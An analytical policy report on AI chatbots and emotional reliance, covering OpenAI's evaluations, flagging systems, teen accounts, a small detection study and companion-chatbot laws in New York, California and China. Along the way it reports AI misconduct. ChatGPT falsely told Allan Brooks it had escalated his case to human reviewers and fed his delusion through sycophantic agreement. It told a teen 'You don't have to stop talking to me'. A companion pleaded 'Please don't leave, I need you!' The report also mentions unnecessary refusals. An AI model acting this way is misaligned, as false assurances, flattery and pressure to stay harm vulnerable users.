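OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance before releasing them. The scores below can be compared only within a single report, because the company changes its tests and graders.

| Report | Model | Share of acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 0.507 |
| | GPT-5, October version | 0.976 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 0.688 |
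| | GPT-5, October version | 0.986 |
| | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 0.989 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.961 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.965 |

The same August 2025 model scored 0.507 in one report and 0.688 in the next, so the size of the October improvement depends heavily on the version of the test. Both versions show a large improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that undesired replies rose from 1.4% with the October model to 5.5% with GPT-5.1 Instant. Early measurements with real users also suggested an increase, though with low confidence. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 more conversational, partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o. The report does not explain the increase, but the qualities those users had asked for could plausibly have made the model slightly worse at discouraging reliance.

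The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) are more realistic because a simulated user reacts to the model's replies and the grader checks each one. A score of 0.961 therefore means that about 4% of replies break the rules. If the errors were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so real users would see far fewer such replies. It also found no increase in undesired replies when it tried the new models with real users. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test.

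### Written rules on support and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that allow a model to comfort people. OpenAI's Model Spec has its rule on real-world ties, and the GPT-6 Astra report describes the aim for users of all ages as not encouraging "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

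In most cases the two documents lead to the same behaviour. Under both, the assistant should sympathise with Ines and encourage Colin to see his friends. They could differ over a housebound widow who has thought carefully about it and is glad to have the assistant as her main company. Anthropic's test gives her opinion more weight than OpenAI's, which depends on whether the relationship undermines her capacity or desire for human relationships. It may not, but that isn't for her alone to decide.

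Colin's case shows the difficulty with asking what people would endorse. He might sincerely say that the assistant is the best thing in his life, and a model can't easily tell whether that is his considered view or a result of his reliance. OpenAI's test avoids this problem, but it requires the model to judge what is happening to a user's friendships based only on what the user has chosen to tell it.

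Both companies apply their rules to everyone, and under both sets of rules the model should respond to the person it is talking to. In that sense, its response is also triggered by the conversation.

### Acting before reliance forms

The main attraction of changing the model for everyone is that it needs no test to flag users and can help people before there is anything to detect. The British trial's results for ordinary adults are some evidence that a better default would help in this way.

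People who join after the change also can't mourn the warmer version, because they never knew it. The harm from a sudden change therefore falls mostly on existing users and mostly in the first months, while the benefit lasts as long as the new default does.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are attached to the assistant, and that a sudden change gives each of them a bad month. Suppose also that the new default keeps 150 people a year from becoming reliant for a year each. Each year's prevented cases amount to 1,800 months of reliance, so if a month of grief is as bad as a month of reliance, the total benefit exceeds the harm sometime in the second year. If the change drove even a few people into a suicidal crisis, the answer could easily be different.

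### Lost comfort and sudden loss

One objection is that a colder model takes comfort away from people who benefit from it. Among the Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, 20% were personal stories about its positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. These stories are self-reported, and people it didn't help may have had less to write about. The British trial found no measurable loss of wellbeing among people who had a colder model. But it recruited ordinary adults, and their average could hide a loss among those with nobody else to talk to.

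This objection is much stronger against a colder default than against the October update, because a model can stay as warm as before with nearly everyone without presenting itself as a replacement for other people. But retraining can affect conversations it wasn't meant to change. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", though it did not blame the October update for them.

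The other objection is that sudden change hurts the most attached users, who are the people it is supposed to help. The Replika study and the complaints about GPT-4o support this. Attached users may also look for a replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some had begun to recreate the model themselves. A homemade version may have none of the safeguards that OpenAI had added by then, so its users could end up less protected than if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in place.

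Users' distress doesn't show whether a change was right, because people who lose something they rely on will be upset whether it was good or bad for them. Even people giving up cigarettes are irritable for a few weeks. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. But a developer could use that argument to dismiss every complaint. To show that a change helped, it would need evidence that people recovered and were seeing more of their friends, and neither OpenAI nor Luka has published any.

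### Notice, gradual change and choice

A developer can reduce the shock of a change without abandoning it, most simply by giving notice. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice in January 2026 but none in August 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, reports that users discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements. Nobody has compared how distressed people were by the two removals, so we don't know whether the warning reduced distress or prolonged it by giving people time to dread the removal.

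A developer could also make the change in small steps. Participants in the British trial came to like the colder models more over a month, which suggests that people can adjust. But attached users watch closely for changes. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 22% of discussions about models concerned shifts in personality within a supposedly stable version. A long series of small unannounced changes could leave these users wondering for months whether their companion was still the same, so a developer would do better to publish the schedule.

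A company could also let people go back to the old version. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, this option lowered mourning for a companion that had turned cold from 50.6 to 39.0. That helped, but mourning was still far above the 8.5 among people whose companion stayed the same. Offering the option to people in that unchanged group raised their mourning to 16.2, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In a Reddit complaint paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a user called GPT-5 a disaster but said life was bearable again once they found the older models in the settings.

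Luka eventually restored the old companion, but only for people who had joined before the change. This spares existing users and still prevents new ones from forming the same attachment. However, it leaves someone like Colin with the version that may be harming him, for as long as the company keeps it running. A time limit would help, provided users know about it from the start.

Letting OpenAI's users adjust the assistant's personality, such as its warmth, has a similar weakness. Ines will probably leave the setting alone, and Colin may turn the warmth all the way up. The cooler default would then apply mainly to people who didn't need it. The developer can limit the damage by letting users control the tone but not the rules about relationships. Colin could have an assistant that jokes with him, uses emoji and remembers his dog's name, but no setting would make it tell him that he needs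 nobody else.

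## Changing the model for flagged users: routing, safety notes and teenage accounts

A cooler default does little for Colin if he can turn his assistant's warmth back up, so the developer may want to treat his account differently from Ines's. OpenAI has announced several systems that change ChatGPT only for certain users or conversations. The effects of a flag last anywhere from a single conversation to several years.

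| System | Trigger | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Signs of acute distress | A different model answers | One conversation or less |
| Safety summary | Signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | Later replies take the earlier signs into account | A limited period, which OpenAI has not specified |
| Trusted Contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious concern | Someone the user has chosen gets a message | One message, though enrolment continues |
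| Account pause | Several conversations that ChatGPT ended over an apparent fixation on violence | The user temporarily loses access | A temporary period |
| ChatGPT for Teens | A stated or estimated age under 18 | Stricter rules apply to every conversation | Until the user turns 18 or proves they are an adult |

### Routing a conversation to another model

ChatGPT has a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked another model. The company had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

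The announcement doesn't give an error rate or describe a way to refuse the switch. A mistaken switch would make little difference to most people. Ines might wait a few seconds longer for a more careful answer and have her usual model back the next day. A mistake could matter more to someone attached to a particular model, because the replies would suddenly seem to come from a different companion. Colin would probably never trigger the router, because his conversations are long and frequent but mostly calm.

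### Notes that outlast the conversation

Routing can't help when the warning signs appeared in an earlier conversation. Safety summaries are meant to cover these cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when it should write one and how long ChatGPT should take each one into account.

OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on difficult test cases spread over several conversations. It did not publish the starting rates. If 39% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 10% to about 14%.

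OpenAI also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that most notes contain a small mistake or, if the scale starts at 1, that five in six are perfect and the sixth is badly wrong, which would be much worse for the people those notes describe. Neither score measures how often the system fails to write a note about someone in danger or writes one about someone who isn't.

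In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so a mistaken note may usually go unnoticed. But if Ines had a mistaken note about self-harm and asked how much of a painkiller is safe to take, she might get a refusal and not know why. The announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read, correct or delete a note.

### Bringing in another person

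Users must opt in to Trusted Contact, which can alert a person they have nominated. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives suicide as the only trigger, while the launch announcement used the broader term self-harm. Before staff review a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

The human review should remove many of the classifier's false positives, but OpenAI hasn't published how many remain. The company acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing. Users can't formally appeal an alert, but they can talk to the contact before the message arrives and remove the contact at any time.

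A version of this for emotional reliance might suit Colin better than a crisis line, because losing touch with people is a large part of his problem. But he would have to sign up for it and name somebody, and he has spent months ignoring the people he might name. An alert about reliance would also be harder to justify. A friend would understand why an alert about suicide risk was urgent, but one about too many evenings with a chatbot might only embarrass Colin.

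Pausing an account is the harshest of these measures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI may do this after ChatGPT has ended several conversations with someone who seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. Waiting for more than one makes it less likely that a single misread remark will lock a user out. OpenAI plans to publish a first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

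### Why none of these systems flags emotional reliance

None of the systems OpenAI has announced puts a lasting flag on an adult's account for emotional reliance. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas for its safety summary methods.

OpenAI must have some way of detecting reliance, because it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of attachment. It is hard to judge how well this works. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified the conversations and for not committing to regular updates.

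Developers have reasonable grounds for not flagging the users counted in that estimate. Some errors are acceptable in a population-wide count but would be unfair to an individual. Developers also have a clearer idea of how to respond to suicidal intent than to emotional reliance, because they can offer a hotline or involve another person. Nobody has yet shown that any particular change to the assistant helps someone in Colin's position.

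### Age as a marker of risk

Age is easier to flag than emotional reliance because everyone has a date of birth. The developer can check its age test against that date, and a wrongly flagged user can use it to prove the mistake.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) justifies treating teenagers differently by citing research on how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, what times of day the person is active and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people discuss as a signal. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage version.

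OpenAI therefore accepts treating more adults as teenagers in order to miss fewer teenagers. Even so, the system reportedly took minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI has not said how often this happens, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of adult users, so an error rate of 1% would affect millions of them.

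If the system moves an adult into the teenage version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that they are an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age. This appeal is much clearer than any the other systems offer, and it works because a passport can prove someone's age, whereas Colin has no document to show that he isn't emotionally reliant.

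Age is a poor marker of reliance itself, though. Most teenagers are presumably not reliant, and the flag misses every reliant adult. OpenAI is using a population-wide strategy within a group it considers more vulnerable, much as English guidelines recommend aftercare for everyone who has harmed themselves. The flag also expires when the user turns 18, regardless of how they are doing. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that adults who want more protection can choose from the available safety settings, but someone who relied on the assistant at 17 may not think to use them.

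### New rules for teenagers

Teenagers get rules aimed directly at emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has consciousness or feelings, particularly personal feelings towards the user. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Sam Altman had earlier called emotional overreliance a "really common thing" among young people.

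The British trial gives some reason to expect these rules to help, because people became more attached to its warmer models, which simulated emotion and showed personal investment. But the trial tested adults, not teenagers. Teenagers can also undo part of the change by setting the chatbot to be warmer and more enthusiastic, as Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out.

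Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, went much further. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, had already recommended in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that nobody under 18 use the app.

A ban like this doesn't depend on training the model to reply well. But it takes the companion away from the most attached teenagers along with everyone else, as Replika's update did, and some of them may lie about their age or move to another app. Mistakes about age also matter more, because an adult wrongly placed in Character.AI's teenage version would lose the main thing the app is for, whereas one placed in ChatGPT's would still have a useful assistant.

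### Tests of the teenage version

The replies teenagers get may have changed much less than the rules. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), researchers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts. They ran about half in the five weeks before the August launch, then repeated them afterwards on similar accounts. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the meantime, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the teenage version. They also didn't measure how far their raters agreed with one another.

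To see how ChatGPT handles relationships, testers sent it 168 prompts from two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old. Most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

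Some of the institute's criticisms seem too strict. It objected to ChatGPT saying "I understand" and naming deep blue as its probable favourite colour, and there is little evidence that remarks like these make people reliant. ChatGPT also refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. But the reply about not having to stop talking is fairly close to what the new rules were meant to prevent.

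Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who spread almost 400 prompts across several chats over three hours never saw one. A teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore use the assistant all evening without a reminder.

The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert. In the institute's other tests, which ran for weeks, parents' accounts received four alerts. Those before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and those after the launch came within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts depend more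 on an account's history than on how serious a disclosure is, but four alerts are very little evidence for that.

OpenAI replied that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said most of the testing might have finished before then, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for longer, but didn't say how many. OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts but not all, and it doesn't explain how ChatGPT talked about friendship. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, but it rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

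In other tests, ChatGPT both omitted needed crisis resources and gave unnecessary ones. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, the share of replies to those prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, though the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one. Teenagers who often see unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

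The institute tested age prediction too, using accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. On 30 October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had improved age prediction to account for signals that emerge as people use ChatGPT.

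### Whether adults should get the same version

In August 2026, the technology writer Mike Elgan argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the teenage version is an admission of guilt. He wrote that OpenAI knows which features foster attachment and can switch them off, but leaves them on for adults because attachment is profitable. He said the company had a definition, a measurement and a fix by October 2025, but gave the safer configuration only to teenagers.

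This overlooks the October 2025 update, which retrained the default model for adults as well, and the rule on real-world ties, which applies at every age. The institute's tests also cast doubt on whether OpenAI can simply switch attachment off, since ChatGPT kept talking like a friend after the rules changed. Elgan's claim that a less humanlike ChatGPT would remain just as useful for information is better supported, because people in the British trial rated the colder models about as helpful as the warmer ones.

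OpenAI argues that identifying teenagers allows it to "treat adults like adults". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that Altman made the same argument for letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica. An adult may decide that a warm companion is worth some risk, and a company should have a good reason before overruling that decision.

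Autonomy is a better argument for letting adults change a setting than for keeping the current default. Ines never asked for an assistant that implies it has feelings, so a default assistant that doesn't imply this wouldn't override any choice she has made. OpenAI could apply the teenage rules on relationships to everyone and let adults turn them off. Colin might well turn them off, but the rules would protect adults who never change their settings.

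The other reply is that teenagers are more vulnerable. Child development experts cited by ABC News agree, though adults can also form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI's advisers seem to share the concern about adults. The Decoder reports that they unanimously opposed a planned adult mode, partly because AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency. If vulnerability is a matter of degree, teenagers' greater vulnerability supports stricter rules for them, but it doesn't show that adults need no protection from the same cues.

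### Thirty invented conversations

To find reliant adults, a developer would need a test for attachment itself. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tried using a general-purpose language model for this in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, originally the kind a viewer might feel for a television presenter.

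The researchers had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user developed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user but no such relationship formed, and the last ten had neither. After every message, Claude read the conversation so far and judged five times whether it was parasocial. They compared three rules for how many of the five judgements had to be positive before the system would block the conversation.

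| Positive judgements needed | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering conversations wrongly blocked | Other conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest rule made no mistakes and caught the parasocial conversations within the first three exchanges. The other two show that the evaluator tends to confuse flattery with attachment, a serious weakness because chatbots flatter many people who aren't attached to them.

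Thirty conversations are far too few to show how the system would perform on a real service. It made no errors on the 20 harmless ones, but even if those had been a random sample of real chats, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. A third of the test conversations were parasocial, whereas OpenAI found signs of attachment in only 0.15% of weekly users.

The conversations were also artificially clear. Claude wrote each one to fit a category and then judged them, and it had to make an attachment visible within 20 messages. One was flagged from its opening line, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they trusted. Colin's attachment took months to develop, and on most nights he may not write anything so revealing. Judging every message five times also uses about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. The researchers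 present the work as a feasibility study and recommend testing with real users.

### Allan Brooks's conversations

Allan Brooks was a real user, although his problem was delusion, not emotional reliance. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he spent 300 hours on the conversation and was in a paranoid state for about three weeks.

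With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, released with the MIT Media Lab that March, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement". Over 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

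These rates show that the classifiers could detect the problem in an extreme case that Adler already knew had gone badly. Researchers would have to run the same classifiers on a random sample of conversations to find out how many other users they would flag. If half of ordinary chats also contained a lot of unwavering agreement, Brooks would have been hard to pick out.

However, the tools rated ChatGPT's behaviour and did not diagnose Brooks. A developer can use such results without labelling anyone's account. If 85% of the model's messages agree unconditionally with a user, the developer can make the next reply less agreeable or suggest starting a new chat, whether or not the user is unwell.

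### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI had not committed to using these classifiers in its product and, Landymore notes, hadn't said whether it already did. A company can learn a great deal when researchers run a classifier on old transcripts, but doing so can't help the users who wrote them.

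Better detection would not have solved everything. Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing the severe psychological effect on him and offering the transcripts. Adler found that the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him, and that later replies were also generic. British gambling companies failed in a similar way when they recorded customers' heavy losses but did not step in. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress.

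ChatGPT also told Brooks several times that it had escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Such a false assurance could harm someone in distress if it persuaded them to wait for help that wasn't coming.

The institute's accounts for 19-year-olds are an example from a newer system. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user had said they were 13, but the account's settings did not change. A developer that wants to know whether a safeguard works should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy, how often a correct flag leads to the intended change, how long the change takes and whether the person is better off afterwards.

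### Privacy and users who hide the signs

These systems have to examine many conversations to find a few people. Trusted Contact limits the intrusion fairly well. OpenAI says a conversation goes to human reviewers only if the user has been warned that their contact may be notified.

Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age from their habits can stop it by verifying their age, but they may have to give Persona a selfie or a passport. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can also object by email. TechRadar reports that some adults placed in the teenage version saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. If they don't want to prove it, they can keep the restrictions meant for teenagers.

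Users also need accurate information about who might find out what they write. The institute published a screenshot in which ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were available. The chatbot may not send alerts itself, but a teenager could easily take its answer to mean that their parents won't be alerted at all.

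Nobody seems to have measured how often people hide signs of emotional reliance to avoid being flagged. The institute's tests show some ways they could. In one script, ChatGPT refused to tell a girl how to cut herself more deeply, and she asked again, saying first that it was for a school project and then that it was for cooking. In another conversation, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then wrote that it was all a joke and ChatGPT should forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. The testers planned these conversations, so the tests can't show how common such behaviour is.

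Users could hide the signs more easily if they knew what triggers a flag, but they couldn't make an informed choice about what to disclose if the rules were secret. Emotional reliance is particularly easy to hide in words. Colin could do it without lying, just by no longer mentioning his friends. His hours of use would be harder to hide, unless he opened a second account or split his evenings between two companies' assistants.

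## Laws in New York, California and China: reminders for all or detection of the dependent

New York, California and China now regulate chatbots that people use for companionship, and all three require some kind of timed reminder. Hours of use are a convenient measure for lawmakers because companies can track them easily and users can't easily hide them. Only China also requires a company to respond when a particular user seems to have become dependent.

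### What the three laws require

| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Services | AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction |
| Duties to everyone | A notice that the AI is not human, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | A notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human | A notice that the service is AI, a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use, and an easy way to leave |
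| Extra duties to minors | None | For known minors, a break reminder at least every three hours and limits on sexual material | No virtual partners or relatives, parental consent under 14, and a special mode |
| What the provider must recognise in a user | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Extreme distress, danger to life, major financial loss, and excessive dependence |
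| Main sanctions | Up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by people who were harmed | Suspension of the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

New York sets out its duties in two short sections of its business law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) covers suicide and self-harm, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers notices. California nearly adopted the same notices. A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have reminded every user, at least every three hours, that the chatbot was not human. The final text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, keeps the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors and adds a suggestion to take a break. An adult like Colin therefore gets no timed reminder in California.

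The two states also define the systems they cover differently. New York's definition depends on what a system is designed to do, including whether it asks personal questions unprompted, while California's depends on what a chatbot can do. A general-purpose assistant like Colin's fits California's wording better. This matters because few people seek comfort from products sold as companions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites British research in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The report also warns that California's long list of exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots.

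China's rules had a similar problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the December 2025 draft might cover only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version (translated in full into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) exempts customer service, work assistants and educational tools, but only if they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. A work assistant could therefore still fall under the rules if someone talks to it every night about his divorce.

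Lawyers also disagree about who gets China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence that covers any user's continuous use. The second reading is probably right, because the draft rules had put the reminder in its own article, which didn't mention dependence.

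### A clock or a judgement about the user

A company needs only a clock to send a timed reminder. Under New York's rule, Ines would see one notice a month, when she opened the app. If Colin talked for four hours on 300 nights a year, he would see about 600, one at the start of each night and another three hours in. The company wouldn't have to guess which of them is in trouble. But the reminders will also reach many people who are not in trouble, such as a novelist working through a long scene with an AI character.

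China's Measures don't define the continuous use that triggers a reminder, so a company might restart the count whenever someone pauses for ten minutes or opens a new chat. Any reminder based on continuous use also misses people who use an assistant often but briefly.

The duty to recognise suicidal thoughts requires more judgement, but a company can usually meet it by responding to what a user says in a conversation. Both American laws require the company to refer users to a crisis service when they express such thoughts. China goes further by requiring providers to collect the details of an emergency contact or guardian when someone registers, and to contact that person if the user's life is clearly in danger. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, by comparison, is optional.

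Dependence is harder to recognise because it may not show in any one conversation. To find the few users who are dependent, a provider has to assess all of them repeatedly, because someone who is fine in March may not be by September. A duty that affects only dependent users therefore requires the provider to monitor everyone. Ines would never see a warning, but the company would still have to examine her use of the app to decide that she didn't need one.

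The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), was more explicit about this. It required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly spoke of suicide. The final Measures drop both requirements but still oblige providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, so a company can't avoid the duty by choosing not to check for dependence.

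When a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it only has to remind the user, with a pop-up or something similarly prominent, that AI generated the replies. A mistaken pop-up takes up a second or two of Ines's time, so even a test that wrongly flags seven people for each one it flags correctly could be worth using if the pop-up does some good. But the pop-up may not help Colin, who already knows he is talking to an AI. If so, the company has monitored all its users without helping the few who are dependent.

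The Measures don't set a standard of accuracy either. Unlike a gambling company, a Chinese provider may have an incentive to flag too many people, since pop-ups cost little and regulators are more likely to punish it for missing someone than for flagging someone wrongly. It could comply by warning nearly everybody, which would turn the high-risk measure into a second reminder for all.

### Whether reminders work

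No published trial seems to have tested whether timed reminders, or statements that a chatbot isn't human, make people less emotionally reliant on an AI. JCOTS acknowledges that legislators would be acting with "untested policy solutions", though it thinks waiting is also risky.

Gambling offers a rough comparison. In 2015, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths published a study of an online slot machine that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive games. A simple message ended 0.67% of the sessions that got that far. A longer one, which added that few people play so long and that the odds don't improve, ended 1.39%. That is about double, but almost 99% of the sessions continued. A message that is free to send might still be worthwhile at 1%, but ending a session is a much smaller change than getting back in touch with friends.

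How a chatbot behaves after the reminder may matter more than the reminder itself. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, quotes a companion that responded to a user trying to leave with "Please don't leave, I need you!" A break reminder is unlikely to work against that. China's Measures require the service to stop when a user asks to leave and forbid it to prolong the conversation.

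The non-human notice is based on the doubtful idea that users become dependent because they forget they are talking to a machine. Participants in the British trial knew they were talking to an AI, and the warmer versions still made them more attached. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes a Chinese academic, Liu Xiaochun, who says systems should remind users that they are talking to a machine when they begin to confuse virtual connections with real ones. Some people do become confused in this way, and a reminder could help them.

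Reminders could even do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that most people who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is, and that some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them. Telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. They based this on earlier research about companions and didn't test the notices, so we don't know how often this happens. A fixed timer makes the notice more likely to arrive at a bad moment, such as when Colin is describing the night his wife left.

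New York's law could help to settle this if a company introduced the notices only in that state. The company could then compare how its users there and in neighbouring states behaved before and after November 2025. It would also have to ask them about loneliness and time with friends, because its records would show only whether they logged off sooner.

### What happened in China

In the first visible response to China's rules, companies withdrew features from everyone. Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, and Qwen, its rival from Alibaba, had let people build characters with a fixed personality and way of speaking. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao announced on 3 July that it would close the feature on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Qwen gave six days' notice that it would disable its humanlike characters, and users would also lose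 their past conversations. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

The Measures didn't require this for adults. They forbid virtual partners only for minors and encourage companionship services for older people. But a provider that offers sustained emotional interaction has to identify minors, watch for dependence and file a safety assessment, so the provider of a large general-purpose app may find it simpler to remove the feature. According to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), Doubao directed users to a separate companion app. That may free the main product from these legal duties, but it also sends the most dependent users to a service built around emotional attachment.

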